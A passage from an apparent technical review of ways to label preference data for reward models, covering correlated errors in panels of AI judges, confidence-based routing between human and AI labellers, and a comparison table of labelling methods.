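Using several AI judges should reduce the influence of any one judge's taste, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n judges is as accurate as the average of

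$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent judges and 100 are worth 4.8. No panel can be worth more than 1/ρ, which here is five. Asking one judge many times, as in the repeat rankings by GPT-4, is close to the extreme case where ρ is 1.

In the Skywork check, combining the two older reward models did not improve on the better one. Their labels matched people's on 69% and 72% of kept pairs separately, and on 71% when combined. The models came from the same company and had similar training, so they probably shared many errors. The committee of six reward models that Yeh and Li tested was more useful, which suggests that the choice of judges matters more than the number.

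A larger panel did well on questions with a correct answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined all the language models it had used as judges, and this panel scored 89.6% on a test of correctness, compared with 87.2% for the paper's best reward model. The reward model did better on Arena votes, scoring 79.8% to the panel's 75.7%. Human labels had guided the reward model's training data, and they seem to have helped most where the answer was a matter of preference.

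As with human annotators, agreement among a panel of AI judges can't reveal the errors they all share. A few hundred human labels on randomly chosen items would show how often a unanimous panel is wrong.

### Dividing items between people and AI

Routing sends each item to whichever judge, human or AI, is likely to do better for the money. Suppose an AI judge gives high-confidence labels to 60% of items, and 90% of those labels are right, compared with 60% of its low-confidence labels. People are right 80% of the time on both groups of items. The AI judge alone would label 78% of items correctly, and people alone would label 80% correctly. If people label only the AI judge's low-confidence items, accuracy rises to 86%, with an average of 0.4 human labels per item.

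The project could then use some of the savings to collect three human labels on each uncertain item, which would bring accuracy to about 90%. Having three people vote on every item would achieve the same accuracy, but would take 3 human labels per item instead of 1.2.

This example assumes that people find the AI judge's difficult items no harder than the others. If people are right on only 65% of those items and 90% of the rest, both people alone and routing would still be 80% accurate overall. Routing would then save 60% of the human labels without making the dataset more accurate.

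Another way to divide the work is by type of question. The Skywork team compared several labelling methods against its own human-checked labels, separately for objective and subjective pairs.

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
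| Same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People outperformed unguided AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, so a small budget for human labels is better spent on the subjective pairs. The last two rows probably overstate the benefit of guidance, because the human-checked labels were made with AI help.

Routing by confidence means people never see the items on which the AI judge is confidently wrong. Confidence also may not identify the items that divide people. In the MultiPref data, an AI judge named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Skywork's second stage has a similar weakness, because a pair passes without further checks if the recorded label and both reward models make the same mistake. A router should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident items.

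### The methods side by side

| Method | Reliability | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and voting | Removes independent errors, keeps shared ones | Fewer items for the same budget | Usually two to three labels per item |
| Discarding disagreements | High on the items that remain, apart from shared errors | Loses close and divisive items | About three labels per item kept, at 20% error |
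| Ratings | Suffer from differences in how people use the scale | Show whether both responses are good or bad | Low when there are many items to rank |
| Pairwise choices | Higher agreement than ratings on the same pairs | Keep every pair, but miss overall quality | Low for two responses, high for ranking many |
| Best-of-N choices | Clearer comparisons, but more chances for human error | Few comparisons between weaker responses | N − 1 comparisons per choice |
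| Ratings, then comparisons | Highest near the cut-off | Neglects weak candidates | Saves most when comparisons are expensive |
| Users screened for attentiveness | Better than unscreened users in simulations | Real prompts, but may lose unusual tastes | No wages, but users see some weaker answers |
| Public votes | Good for visitors' tastes, weak on correctness | Limited to the site's visitors | Low |
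| Bonuses for agreement | May reward shared shortcuts | Discourage minority answers | Bonuses plus some repeat labels |
| Search and AI tools for annotators | Can remove errors that annotators share | Detailed guidelines may narrow the range of views | More time per label |
| AI filter guided by people | People agreed with 86% of kept labels | Millions of items, mostly English and uncontroversial | About 100,000 human labels, plus computing |
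| Panel of AI judges | Limited by shared errors | Any item, but only the judges' tastes | Low, plus a human check |
| Routing between people and AI | Can beat either alone if their weaknesses differ | Keeps all items, but can miss confident AI errors | Human labels on only some items |
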